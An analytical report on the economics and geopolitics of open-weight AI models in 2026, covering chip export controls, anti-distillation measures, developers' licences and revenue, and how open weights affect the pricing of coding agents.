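American export controls ban the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Chinese companies have got around part of this shortage by renting chips in other countries, since a developer in Beijing can run a training job in Thailand over the internet. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot did this for K3, using restricted Nvidia Blackwell servers (Quartz, 2026).

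A rough calculation shows why one overseas data centre could matter. If Moonshot pretrained K3, which has 104 billion active weights, on the 20 trillion tokens in Huang's example, it needed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb. That would take nearly five months on a thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second, a plausible rate for recent Nvidia chips. Experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers need more chips. Two days after K3's launch, demand neared the limit of Moonshot's capacity, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions.

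The US government has now restricted renting as well. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this rented access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

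That forecast implies that major releases are now about six months apart. K3.1 Pro was roughly two months behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. If each new flagship starts two months behind and nobody else publishes anything better, the lag grows to about eight months just before the next release, or 14 months if releases are a year apart. The forecast is anonymous and may be wrong, and other developers could publish better models between releases. But the forecast suggests that people close to Moonshot consider chips a serious constraint.

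Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that distillation undermines them by giving Chinese labs another way to catch up. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, a lab with plenty of copied text but few chips would struggle to use that text.

### What closed labs do about it, and what it costs their customers

OpenAI's main defence is to hide its models' reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on November 20, describes an experiment in which copies of the same student model were trained either on a teacher's exact reasoning or on summaries and final answers. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. This supports hiding the reasoning, but summaries may still help a competitor. Other research has found that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from an answer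 and a summary, and that students benefit from training on the reconstructions.

OpenAI now scans tool calls for leaked reasoning before they reach the customer. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), its service also discards the reasoning that followed an earlier message if the customer edits that message. A harness that corrects or shortens a conversation could therefore lose some of the model's earlier thinking. O'Shei, a developer, objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them to notice when an agent is going wrong. An open-weight model avoids this problem because whoever runs it can read everything it writes.

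Labs also close accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI has banned thousands or even tens of thousands in a week, often by removing whole networks at once. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for education, security research and start-ups because fraudsters often posed as these customers. Proxy services mix distillation with ordinary requests, so bans probably also catch some people who only wanted to use the model, though neither company has published an error rate.

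The security agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the text is less useful for training. This is more troubling than a ban, which the customer can see and appeal. A customer the lab suspects by mistake would get worse code and might never find out why.

Restrictions on foreign users can also cut off domestic ones. In June the US government required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Without warning, businesses in allied countries lost a tool they relied on. The order apparently arose from fears about hacking, not distillation.

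### How to tell copying from independent progress

If Moonshot's progress slows in 2027, the kinds of tasks affected would help show whether the cause was chip restrictions or lost access to closed models. The timing would not, because the chip rule and OpenAI's stronger defences arrived in the same month. Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically takes a lot of computing but little text from other models. If Moonshot's models keep improving at those tasks but stall on work that has no automatic check, such as judging a design or handling a vague request, the likelier cause would be lost access to closed models. If they stall on both, the chip restrictions would more likely be responsible.

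Published weights also allow a more direct test. A closed lab could plant rare, harmless patterns in its answers to suspicious accounts, such as an odd but valid way of naming variables, and then check whether a new open-weight model reproduces them unusually often. A match would be strong evidence of copying, and independent researchers could repeat the check on the same weights. The test would not show how much the copied text had helped. Measuring that would require training the same base model with and without the closed model's outputs and comparing the results. Only Moonshot has the training data to do this for K3.

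## Why do developers give the weights away?

A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell access to a model it paid to train. Developers accept this because a free model can bring customers to their own paid service, win over users who would never send them data, or raise demand for something else they sell. Many also keep something for themselves, such as their best model or the right to host the released model commercially. Z.ai, whose accounts are public, does not yet earn enough to cover its research costs, and investors pay the difference.

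### Customers abroad

Moonshot AI's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were cheap and good at coding. In July 2026, its K3 model made the front page of the New York Times.

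Open weights also help Chinese developers reach companies that don't trust them with data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on Ai2's Olmo models, told Turing Post that Chinese developers see few alternatives because they know American technology companies won't sign up for a service that sends data to China. Those companies might still run a Chinese model on American servers, although their IT departments may ask whether the model itself is safe.

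### A paid service for a free model

Most customers who like a model of K3's size will pay somebody to run it for them, and the developer is an obvious choice. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, passed $100 million about a month after it released K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access to Moonshot's limited computing capacity. Annual recurring revenue reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

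Z.ai used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. But in the first half of 2026, its API and related services made up 86.5% of revenue, bringing in 825 million yuan, up from 29 million a year earlier, as 李 (2026) reports in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. Programming accounts for much of the growth, because coding agents use so many tokens.

Neither company's figures show how many customers came because the weights were open. Both companies released much better models during this period, which would have attracted customers even if the weights had been closed. But Z.ai's results show that a company can sell a lot of access to models that its competitors are free to host.

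### Chips, clouds and advertising

Other companies give models away because they sell something that people use with those models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips. If a few closed labs bought most of its chips, those labs could design their own and cut into Nvidia's profits, as Lambert argued in *Interconnects* (2026). Open-weight models spread demand for chips across many more buyers, so Nvidia supports them and publishes its own family, Nemotron.

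Cloud companies charge for the computers that run a model, no matter who made the model. This probably helps explain why Amazon released Ergo's weights, though customers can also run Ergo on a competing cloud.

Meta's motive is less direct, because it earns its money from advertising. Before Meta published Muse Spark Open, Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* predicted that opening a model of that quality would severely slow revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling tokens. However, hurting competitors does not in itself earn Meta money. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, says that Meta makes no money directly from its open or closed models and has no cloud business through which to sell them. In a March 2026 *Interconnects* episode, Lambert said he thinks very few companies have a real financial reason to build open models.

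### Recruiting and national policy

Publishing weights may also help with hiring, since researchers get public credit for models that others study and build on. DeepSeek is a likely example. Lambert describes the company as "fairly ideological" about creating and sharing knowledge, and says its success led other Chinese companies to treat open release as the normal way to start. Outsiders can't easily tell how much openness helps DeepSeek recruit.

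Chinese developers also benefit from each other's releases. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues that they build on their competitors' published ideas far more systematically than American labs do, so good methods spread faster. Lambert also predicts that most countries will need open models to develop AI under their own control. A company gains influence when these national projects build on its model.

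The American government wants that influence too. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models, and Lambert runs the ATOM Project, a campaign for the same goal. American open models then fell far behind. Until October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

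### Licences that charge the hosts

Z.ai has generally published GLM under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company can therefore host GLM without paying Z.ai.

Moonshot started from the same text but has added more conditions. Its July 2025 licence for K2 required only that very large products display the model's name, as Willison notes. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 also requires a company that sells access to language models to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 months. This limit, which Interconnected calls "comically low", counts all revenue and not just sales of K3, so almost every inference provider exceeds it.

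Companies of any size can still use K3 internally for free. They can also build it into a product if customers reach it only through particular features or a harness, which seems to exempt coding assistants. Alibaba closed that gap in its licence for Qwen3.8-Max by naming coding assistants explicitly, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

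| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Who must display the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| GLM (MIT licence) | Nobody | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell model access, above $20 million a year in total revenue | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Model hosts and coding assistants, above $50 million a year | Same thresholds as K3 |
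| Muse Spark Open | Any company above $20 million a month in total revenue | Every product that uses it |

Meta's terms are the strictest of the four. They include rules on acceptable use and cover the model's outputs, so a developer who trains another model on those outputs can't be sure what is allowed. But Lambert says almost nobody has obeyed the display rules in earlier licences, and he expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

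Agreements with hosts are easier to enforce, because the large hosts are few and advertise what they sell. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*. The talks were at an early stage when Reuters reported them, and the companies had not settled how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot already had similar deals with smaller hosts, including the Chinese company Chinasoft International.

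### Selling first, publishing later

Moonshot also offers each new model only through its own service for a short time before publishing the weights. It opened its service for K3 on July 16 and published the weights 11 days later. At June's sales rate of $300 million a year, 11 days would bring in only about $9 million. K3 probably brought in more than that, but a capacity shortage limited its sales. The delay may help Moonshot more by giving it time to sign contracts with hosts before they can download the model.

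A developer can also publish a reduced version. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and has a shorter context window than the version on Alibaba's service, which also takes images and video. Losing image input matters for a coding agent because Alibaba had trained the model to check its work visually, for instance by viewing a web page it has just built, and the downloadable version can't do that.

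### Closed flagships

The surest way to keep customers is to publish only the second-best model. Alibaba withheld the weights of its Max models from January 2025 until August 2026, when it published Qwen3.8-Max shortly after Moonshot published K3. It returned to withholding them three months later with Qwen4-Max, which launched on November 16. The model has 2.4 trillion weights and is available only through Alibaba's own API and apps, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Alibaba promised smaller versions soon.

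Alibaba probably kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private to attract customers to its cloud business, the largest in China. It has the machines to serve those customers itself, and a model they can't get elsewhere gives them a reason to use its cloud. Moonshot, by contrast, is short of chips and needs other companies to meet demand for its models. Alibaba did not have a clear lead to protect. Its own charts put Qwen4-Max just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE (75.7% to 74.2%) but far behind Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (48.5% to 67.2%).

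Meta released a closed and an open model within three days of each other in October. It kept the weights of the stronger one, Muse Wonder, private. According to Kitson, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as reasons. Lambert thinks the open one, Muse Spark Open, is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already released version 1.3. Meta can therefore put pressure on other labs' prices without giving away its best model.

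### Can open release pay for the next model?

These companies can afford a single training run. By the earlier estimate, pretraining K3 took about 3.3 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $17 million at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. Moonshot's revenue in June was about $25 million. Z.ai keeps about 25% of its API revenue after the cost of serving customers. If Moonshot kept the same share of its revenue, it could pay for the run in three months.

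But the final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model, which also includes staff, failed experiments and reinforcement learning. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $300 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was 954 million yuan. After the cost of providing its services, it had a gross profit of 252 million yuan, enough to cover 12% of its research spending, and it lost 2.07 billion yuan overall. Gross profit had grown from a year earlier, but the increase covered less than 30% of the increase in research spending, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

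Z.ai did much better over the summer, and its annualised revenue reached $1.6 billion in August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Management multiplied August's revenue by 12 to get this figure, so the company took in around 900 million yuan that month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. At the API's earlier margin of 24.6%, that would leave about 220 million yuan, or 62% of average monthly research spending in the first half. Z.ai could cover its research spending fairly soon if sales keep growing, but it is also training a larger model, which will raise that spending.

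For now, investors fund the developers. In July Z.ai sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion, enough to cover about six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May, and in September it was seeking another $3 billion from a Hong Kong listing, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). By October investors valued it at about $50 billion, more than 160 times its annualised revenue in June, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*. Investors are paying for growth that has not happened yet, and they can lose confidence. Z.ai's share price fell by about 60% from its peak in June to the end of August.

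Lambert considers money the deciding factor in the long run. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that demand for open models is large, but supply depends on whether anyone can afford to keep making them. Open-weight developers have the talent and computing power to stay close on well-known benchmarks, but each generation costs more, and only revenue from customers will keep investors interested. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and the effects to show in their models three to nine months later.

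The predicted trouble had not arrived by autumn, when Moonshot and Z.ai could both raise billions. They may still be heading towards it, since neither has shown that it can fund its research from sales. Moonshot's new licence, delayed releases and planned listing are what one would expect from a company that knows this.

### What would make a developer stop?

A developer has less reason to publish its weights once it can serve all its customers itself, as Alibaba can. Moonshot could do the same if its listing pays for enough chips. American chip restrictions give Moonshot more reason to publish, because they make it more dependent on foreign hosts that already have the hardware.

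Losing access to foreign customers would also remove a reason to publish. Lambert says Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so better American models could take many of those customers. The US government could also cut off access to them, and Moonshot's licence has made this easier. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that downloading published weights may count as a transfer of information that is exempt from trade restrictions. But a revenue-sharing contract is plainly a business transaction, and Interconnected points out that officials could therefore block it by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might add the company to a trade blacklist.

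China may impose limits of its own. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It is unclear whether the final rules will cover general coding models with strong hacking skills. If they do, developers would have to weaken those models or keep them closed, because anyone in the world can download published weights. The week after the proposal, Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. It could still publish a model slightly worse at hacking than the best closed one, and that limit rises whenever closed models improve.

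A developer that stops releasing weights while its competitors continue puts itself at a disadvantage. While Alibaba kept its Max models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns as the leading open-weight developer and got the attention that came with it. Interconnects argues that bans have a similar problem, because training a model slightly behind the frontier is cheap enough that if one country forbids publication, a developer in another will eventually publish something comparable. But Z.ai already has stock market investors and Moonshot soon may, so both could come under pressure to close their best models at about the same time.

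## What do open weights do to the price of coding agents?

Open weights limit what developers can charge for closed models, because customers can buy access to a similar open-weight model from any company with the hardware to run it. The limit seems tightest for small, cheap models. OpenAI's cheapest model cost about 90% less at the end of September 2026 than in June, while the main token prices of Anthropic's most expensive one did not change. Competition from open-weight models probably explains part of the cuts, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also undercutting each other. The best open-weight model is no longer especially cheap, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same basic prices as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

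### Hosts that didn't pay for the training

Anthropic sets the price of Claude, and no other company can copy the model and sell it for less. That price has to cover the chips that run Claude and, for Anthropic to make a profit, the research and training too. A company that hosts an open-weight model did not pay to train it, so it can profit at any price above its running costs. If it charges much more than that, another host can offer the same model for less, which pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

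Z.ai has a margin of about 25% on its API, so a rival host of its GLM models with the same costs could undercut it by at most about a quarter before losing money. A more efficient host could go lower, while a revenue-sharing deal like the one Moonshot wants for K3 would raise the lowest price a host could charge.

The developer of a closed model can still charge more if the model does better work. If an open-weight model finishes a task for $1 and a closed one for $3, the closed model's work has to be worth at least $2 more to the customer. For a programmer who costs $60 an hour, that is two minutes of work. Open weights therefore put pressure mainly on the price of closed models that don't save people time or produce better results than open-weight ones.

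Switching is also easy. Programmers can try a new model by changing one setting in a harness such as OpenCode, as Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Some products now choose the model for them. According to Patience, Google's Gemini agent picks one for each job based on quality and cost, though for now only between Gemini and Claude. Patience writes that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A closed lab may have to cut its prices because customers could leave, even if few of them do.

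### What makes up an agent's bill

An agent's harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so the bill grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose the conversation starts with C tokens of instructions and grows by a tokens per step, which cover the model's last reply and the output of the command it ran. Step 1 sends C tokens, step 2 sends C + a, step 3 sends C + 2a, and step n sends C + (n − 1)a. Adding up all n steps gives:

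total input = nC + an(n − 1)/2

If a task takes 40 steps, and the conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step, the agent sends 1.96 million tokens in total. But the conversation is only 88,000 tokens long at the last step. The other 1.87 million tokens are repeats, and the service can reuse its stored calculations for them. Providers call these repeated tokens cached input and charge much less for them.

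Moonshot AI launched K3 at $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, the bill is:

| Charge | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 88,000 | $3.00 | $0.26 |
| Cached input | 1,872,000 | $0.30 | $0.56 |
| Output | 20,000 | $15.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | | | $1.13 |

Without caching, all 1.96 million input tokens would cost $3 per million and the total would be $6.18. The example assumes that every repeated token, 95.5% of the input, comes from the cache. Moonshot AI reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding on its own service, and at exactly 90% the bill would rise to $1.42.

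A host therefore needs good caching to compete on price. K3's new form of attention doesn't work well with ordinary caching software, so Moonshot wrote caching software that supports it and contributed the code to vLLM, which many hosts use. Without it, those hosts could hardly have matched Moonshot's price.

Cached input makes up even more of the cost of longer tasks. With 200 steps instead of 40, the same agent would cost $15.14, more than 13 times as much, and cached input's share of the bill would rise from half to 82%. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic also attributes most of the cost of coding agents to cached input. Woolf puts its share of "token expenditure" at 96% to 99%. That matches its share of the tokens in these two examples, but its share of the cost is lower because cached tokens are so cheap.

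Anthropic also used to charge up to twice its normal rate for requests of more than 200,000 tokens, a length the example agent would pass after 96 steps. It dropped the surcharge for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows*.

### Open and closed prices compared

The next table applies the 40-step example to other models, using prices their developers set between April and October 2026. The three token prices are in dollars per million tokens. The comparison uses the same number of tokens for every model, although in practice the number differs between models.

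| Model | Weights | New input | Cached input | Output | 40-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | $3.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 | $2.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | $1.13 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | $1.13 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 2.00 | 0.20 (assumed) | 10.00 | $0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | $0.56 |
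| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.28 | $0.02 |

The task costs the same with Claude Opus 5.5 as with K3. Opus 5.5's prices for new input and output are a third higher, but Anthropic charges less for cached input. Anthropic also charges extra to store text in the cache, which would add 9 cents to the task with Opus 5.5 and 22 cents with Fable 5.1.

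Willison noted that K3.1 Pro's prices, $2 and $10, are the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's and half of Opus 5.5's. But if Moonshot kept the 90% discount on cached input that it gave for K3, cached input would cost $0.20, and K3.1 Pro would cost a third more than GPT-6.1 Sol on this task and only a third less than Opus 5.5.

At the cheap end, the price difference used to be very large. In *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models*, O'Claire (2026) found that in June DeepSeek V4 cost $0.09 per million tokens and an Anthropic model cost $5.00, and wondered whether DeepSeek had low costs or was taking a loss to win customers. Z.ai's positive margin suggests that at least one open-weight developer charges more than its running costs. A host that didn't make the model also has little to gain from selling it at a loss for long.

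### The cost of a finished task

Customers pay for tokens, but what they want is a finished task. If they can tell when an attempt has failed and simply try again, the average cost of a success is:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose an open-weight model costs half as much as a closed one for every kind of token but needs 60 steps where the closed model needs 40. The extra steps also make the conversation longer, so by the formula for total input, an attempt with the open model costs 81% more than it would with 40 steps. This reduces the saving per attempt from 50% to 9%. If the open model also succeeds 80% of the time and the closed model 90%, each finished task costs about 2% more with the open model, not counting the time people spend finding the failures.

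The effort setting can affect the price as much as the choice of model. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that saving holds at the default effort, but Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that, at maximum effort, the model cost the testing company $5.98 per task on its Intelligence Index and $8,708 for the full set of tests. The model wrote 260 million tokens, about three times the median for comparable models. At $20 per million, that output cost about $5,200, or 60% of the total. Cached input matters less in these tests than in a long programming session, so a model that writes a lot loses more of its price advantage in the tests.

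When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% in July, it published a chart comparing Luna with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on quality and cost per task. Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek at its old price. OpenAI chose the test and made the chart, so it had no reason to favor DeepSeek.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. Luna's new input and output prices were about 98% lower than Fable 5's, so nearly all of the saving comes from lower prices rather than from using fewer tokens. A cheap closed model can therefore take work away from expensive closed models, just as an open-weight one can.

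### The cuts of 2026

Reports of the price cuts are hard to compare because they calculate percentages from different starting prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives a headline figure of 60%, which compares Opus 5.5's price per token with that of the bigger Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper per token than Opus 5, the model it replaced, and Anthropic estimates that whole tasks cost 40% less. In the 40-step example, the new prices save 40% even if Opus 5.5 uses as many tokens as Opus 5.

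| Date | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 80% less, now $0.20 and $1.20. GPT-5.6 Terra: 20% less, now $2 and $12 | Their launch prices |
| August 10 | Claude Sonnet 5: stays at $2 and $10 | A price rise that Anthropic had planned |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol: input 20% less, now $4; output 33% less, now $20 | Its launch price |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1: cached input 75% less, now $0.25 | Claude Fable 5 |
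| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5: input and output 20% less, cached input 60% less | Claude Opus 5 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol: 50% less, now $2 and $10 | The August price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna: input 50% less, now $0.10; output 58% less, now $0.50 | The July price of GPT-5.6 Luna |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol: cached input 50% less, now $0.10 | GPT-6 Sol, released a week earlier |

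OpenAI guaranteed the August price of GPT-5.6 Sol only until November 21, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), though its successor cost half as much by then. The price of cached input for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from $0.50 to $0.40, according to a table on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises "near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price", a comparison with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra rather than an earlier Sol. The 40-step task costs $0.56 with GPT-6.1 Sol, 71% less than the $1.98 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol at launch.

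### Did open weights cause the cuts?

OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute their price cuts to better efficiency. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the low-level programs that run its models, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if these gains don't overlap, together they lower costs by only about 30%. That could explain the 20% price cut for Terra but not the 80% cut for Luna. OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements, so its published figures may leave out some of the savings.

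Efficiency makes it harder to explain which models OpenAI chose for price cuts. OpenAI measured the savings on Sol but did not lower Sol's price in July. It made by far the biggest cut to Luna, which competed most directly with cheap open-weight models. When OpenAI cut Sol's price three weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) named both Anthropic and Chinese models as growing competition.

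Efficiency better explains some of the September cuts. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5, and as a new model, it could have a different design. OpenAI likewise credited caching and inference for the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*). Lower costs make a price cut affordable, but a company without competitors could keep the savings as profit.

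Cheaper hardware probably contributed little to such sudden price cuts, because replacing chips across many data centres takes years. In its July announcement, OpenAI attributed the savings it measured to software. Microsoft's next inference chip, which the company says will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading systems, is not due until 2027.

The timing of the price cuts best fits rivalry between the closed labs. OpenAI and Anthropic announced cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22. Anthropic priced cached input for Opus 5.5 at 5% of the normal input price, and OpenAI moved to the same 5% a week later. In Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, calls this a price war. Closed labs have also made large cuts before an open-weight model caught up. In November 2025 Anthropic priced Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per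 million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, two-thirds less than Opus 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5.

Many journalists give Chinese models most of the credit for price cuts at American labs. Liu (2026) makes that case in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, and *미국 AI 기업들, 사용료 파격 인하…중국산 저가 공세에 '맞불'* (최, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that American labs were cutting prices to hold off Chinese rivals. Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) reports that by June, large companies and start-ups unhappy with rising AI bills were using more low-cost models, some of them Chinese. But complaints about cost put pressure on prices even without open weights, because customers can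 also switch between closed models.

If open weights limit prices, the biggest cuts should be to the models that have good, cheap open-weight substitutes. The 40-step example gives roughly that pattern:

| Model line | Task cost in June or July | Task cost at the end of September | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $0.40 | $0.04 | 91% |
| OpenAI Sol | $1.98 | $0.56 | 71% |
| Anthropic Opus | $1.88 | $1.13 | 40% |
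| Anthropic Fable | $3.75 | $2.35 | 37% |

In June, the task cost 17 times as much with Luna as with DeepSeek V4 Flash at its April launch price. After the July cut, it cost about 3.4 times as much with Luna, and with GPT-6 Luna about 1.6 times as much. OpenAI's costs alone probably don't explain why its price came so close to DeepSeek's. Willison wrote that the July cut "completely changes the landscape" for low-priced models.

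The table is not proof, for two reasons. First, small models may simply be easier to make more efficient, which would produce the same pattern. Second, DeepSeek launched V4 Flash in April, yet OpenAI still priced Luna at $1 and $6 in June, so something must have changed its mind within five weeks. Kimi K3 came out in between, but its input price was three times Luna's, so it was hardly a direct threat. OpenAI may have found that customers were more sensitive to price than it expected. Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already signalling large cuts in mid-July in response to both Claude and low-cost Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) likewise describes customers as increasingly interested in price.

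Open-weight competition is therefore a likely cause of the Luna cuts. It is a weaker explanation for the cuts to Opus and Sol, because there the closed labs were responding to each other. Both pressures can act at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* presents Opus 5 as a response to both GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese rivals. Outsiders cannot tell how much each pressure contributed to a given cut without the companies' internal costs and sales forecasts.

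Better models still sell for more. In October, Opus 5.5 scored three points higher than K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index and cost twice as much per token. Google planned to raise Gemini 4 Argon's introductory rates to $4 and $20 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). That would also be twice the price of K3.1 Pro, which scored only 2.4 points lower on DeepSWE. If Google can keep its customers at that price, open weights only loosely limit the prices of the best models.

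### Open-weight developers raise prices too

Moonshot charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens when it launched K2 in July 2025. A year later, K3 launched at five times the input price and six times the output price. K3 uses about three times as many active weights per token, so the extra computing explains some of the increase but probably not all of it. Moonshot was also short of chips, and K3 was good enough that customers would pay more.

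Once the weights are public, competition from other hosts limits what Moonshot can charge, but only if those hosts have enough hardware. For a model as large as K3, a chip shortage can keep the price well above the running cost.

Closed models limit open-weight prices in turn. On September 29 OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. On October 23 Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro at the same prices, a third less than K3 cost at launch. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so it should need about as much computing per token. Moonshot may have found a more efficient way to run it, but the identical prices suggest that it also looked at what OpenAI was charging. Moonshot still sells a version that is two to three times faster for twice the price, except for cached input.

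### What it costs to run the model yourself

A company can avoid the hosts' prices by running K3.1 Pro itself, but then it pays for the hardware even when no one is using it. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost $320 an hour, or about $230,000 for a 30-day month.

If the 40-step task costs $0.75 on Moonshot's service, that money would buy about 307,000 tasks. A programmer who gives an agent 20 such tasks on each of 22 working days uses 440 a month, so the company would need about 700 of these programmers to break even. To break even against GPT-6.1 Sol, at $0.56 per task, it would need about 930. It would also need engineers to keep the system running.

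Sixty-four modern chips could handle 307,000 tasks a month. That workload averages about 2,400 output tokens and 10,000 new input tokens per second, which uses a small share of the chips' computing capacity. A single company's programmers mostly work at the same time of day, so its chips do little at night. A host with customers around the world can use the same chips to serve far more people and charge each of them less.

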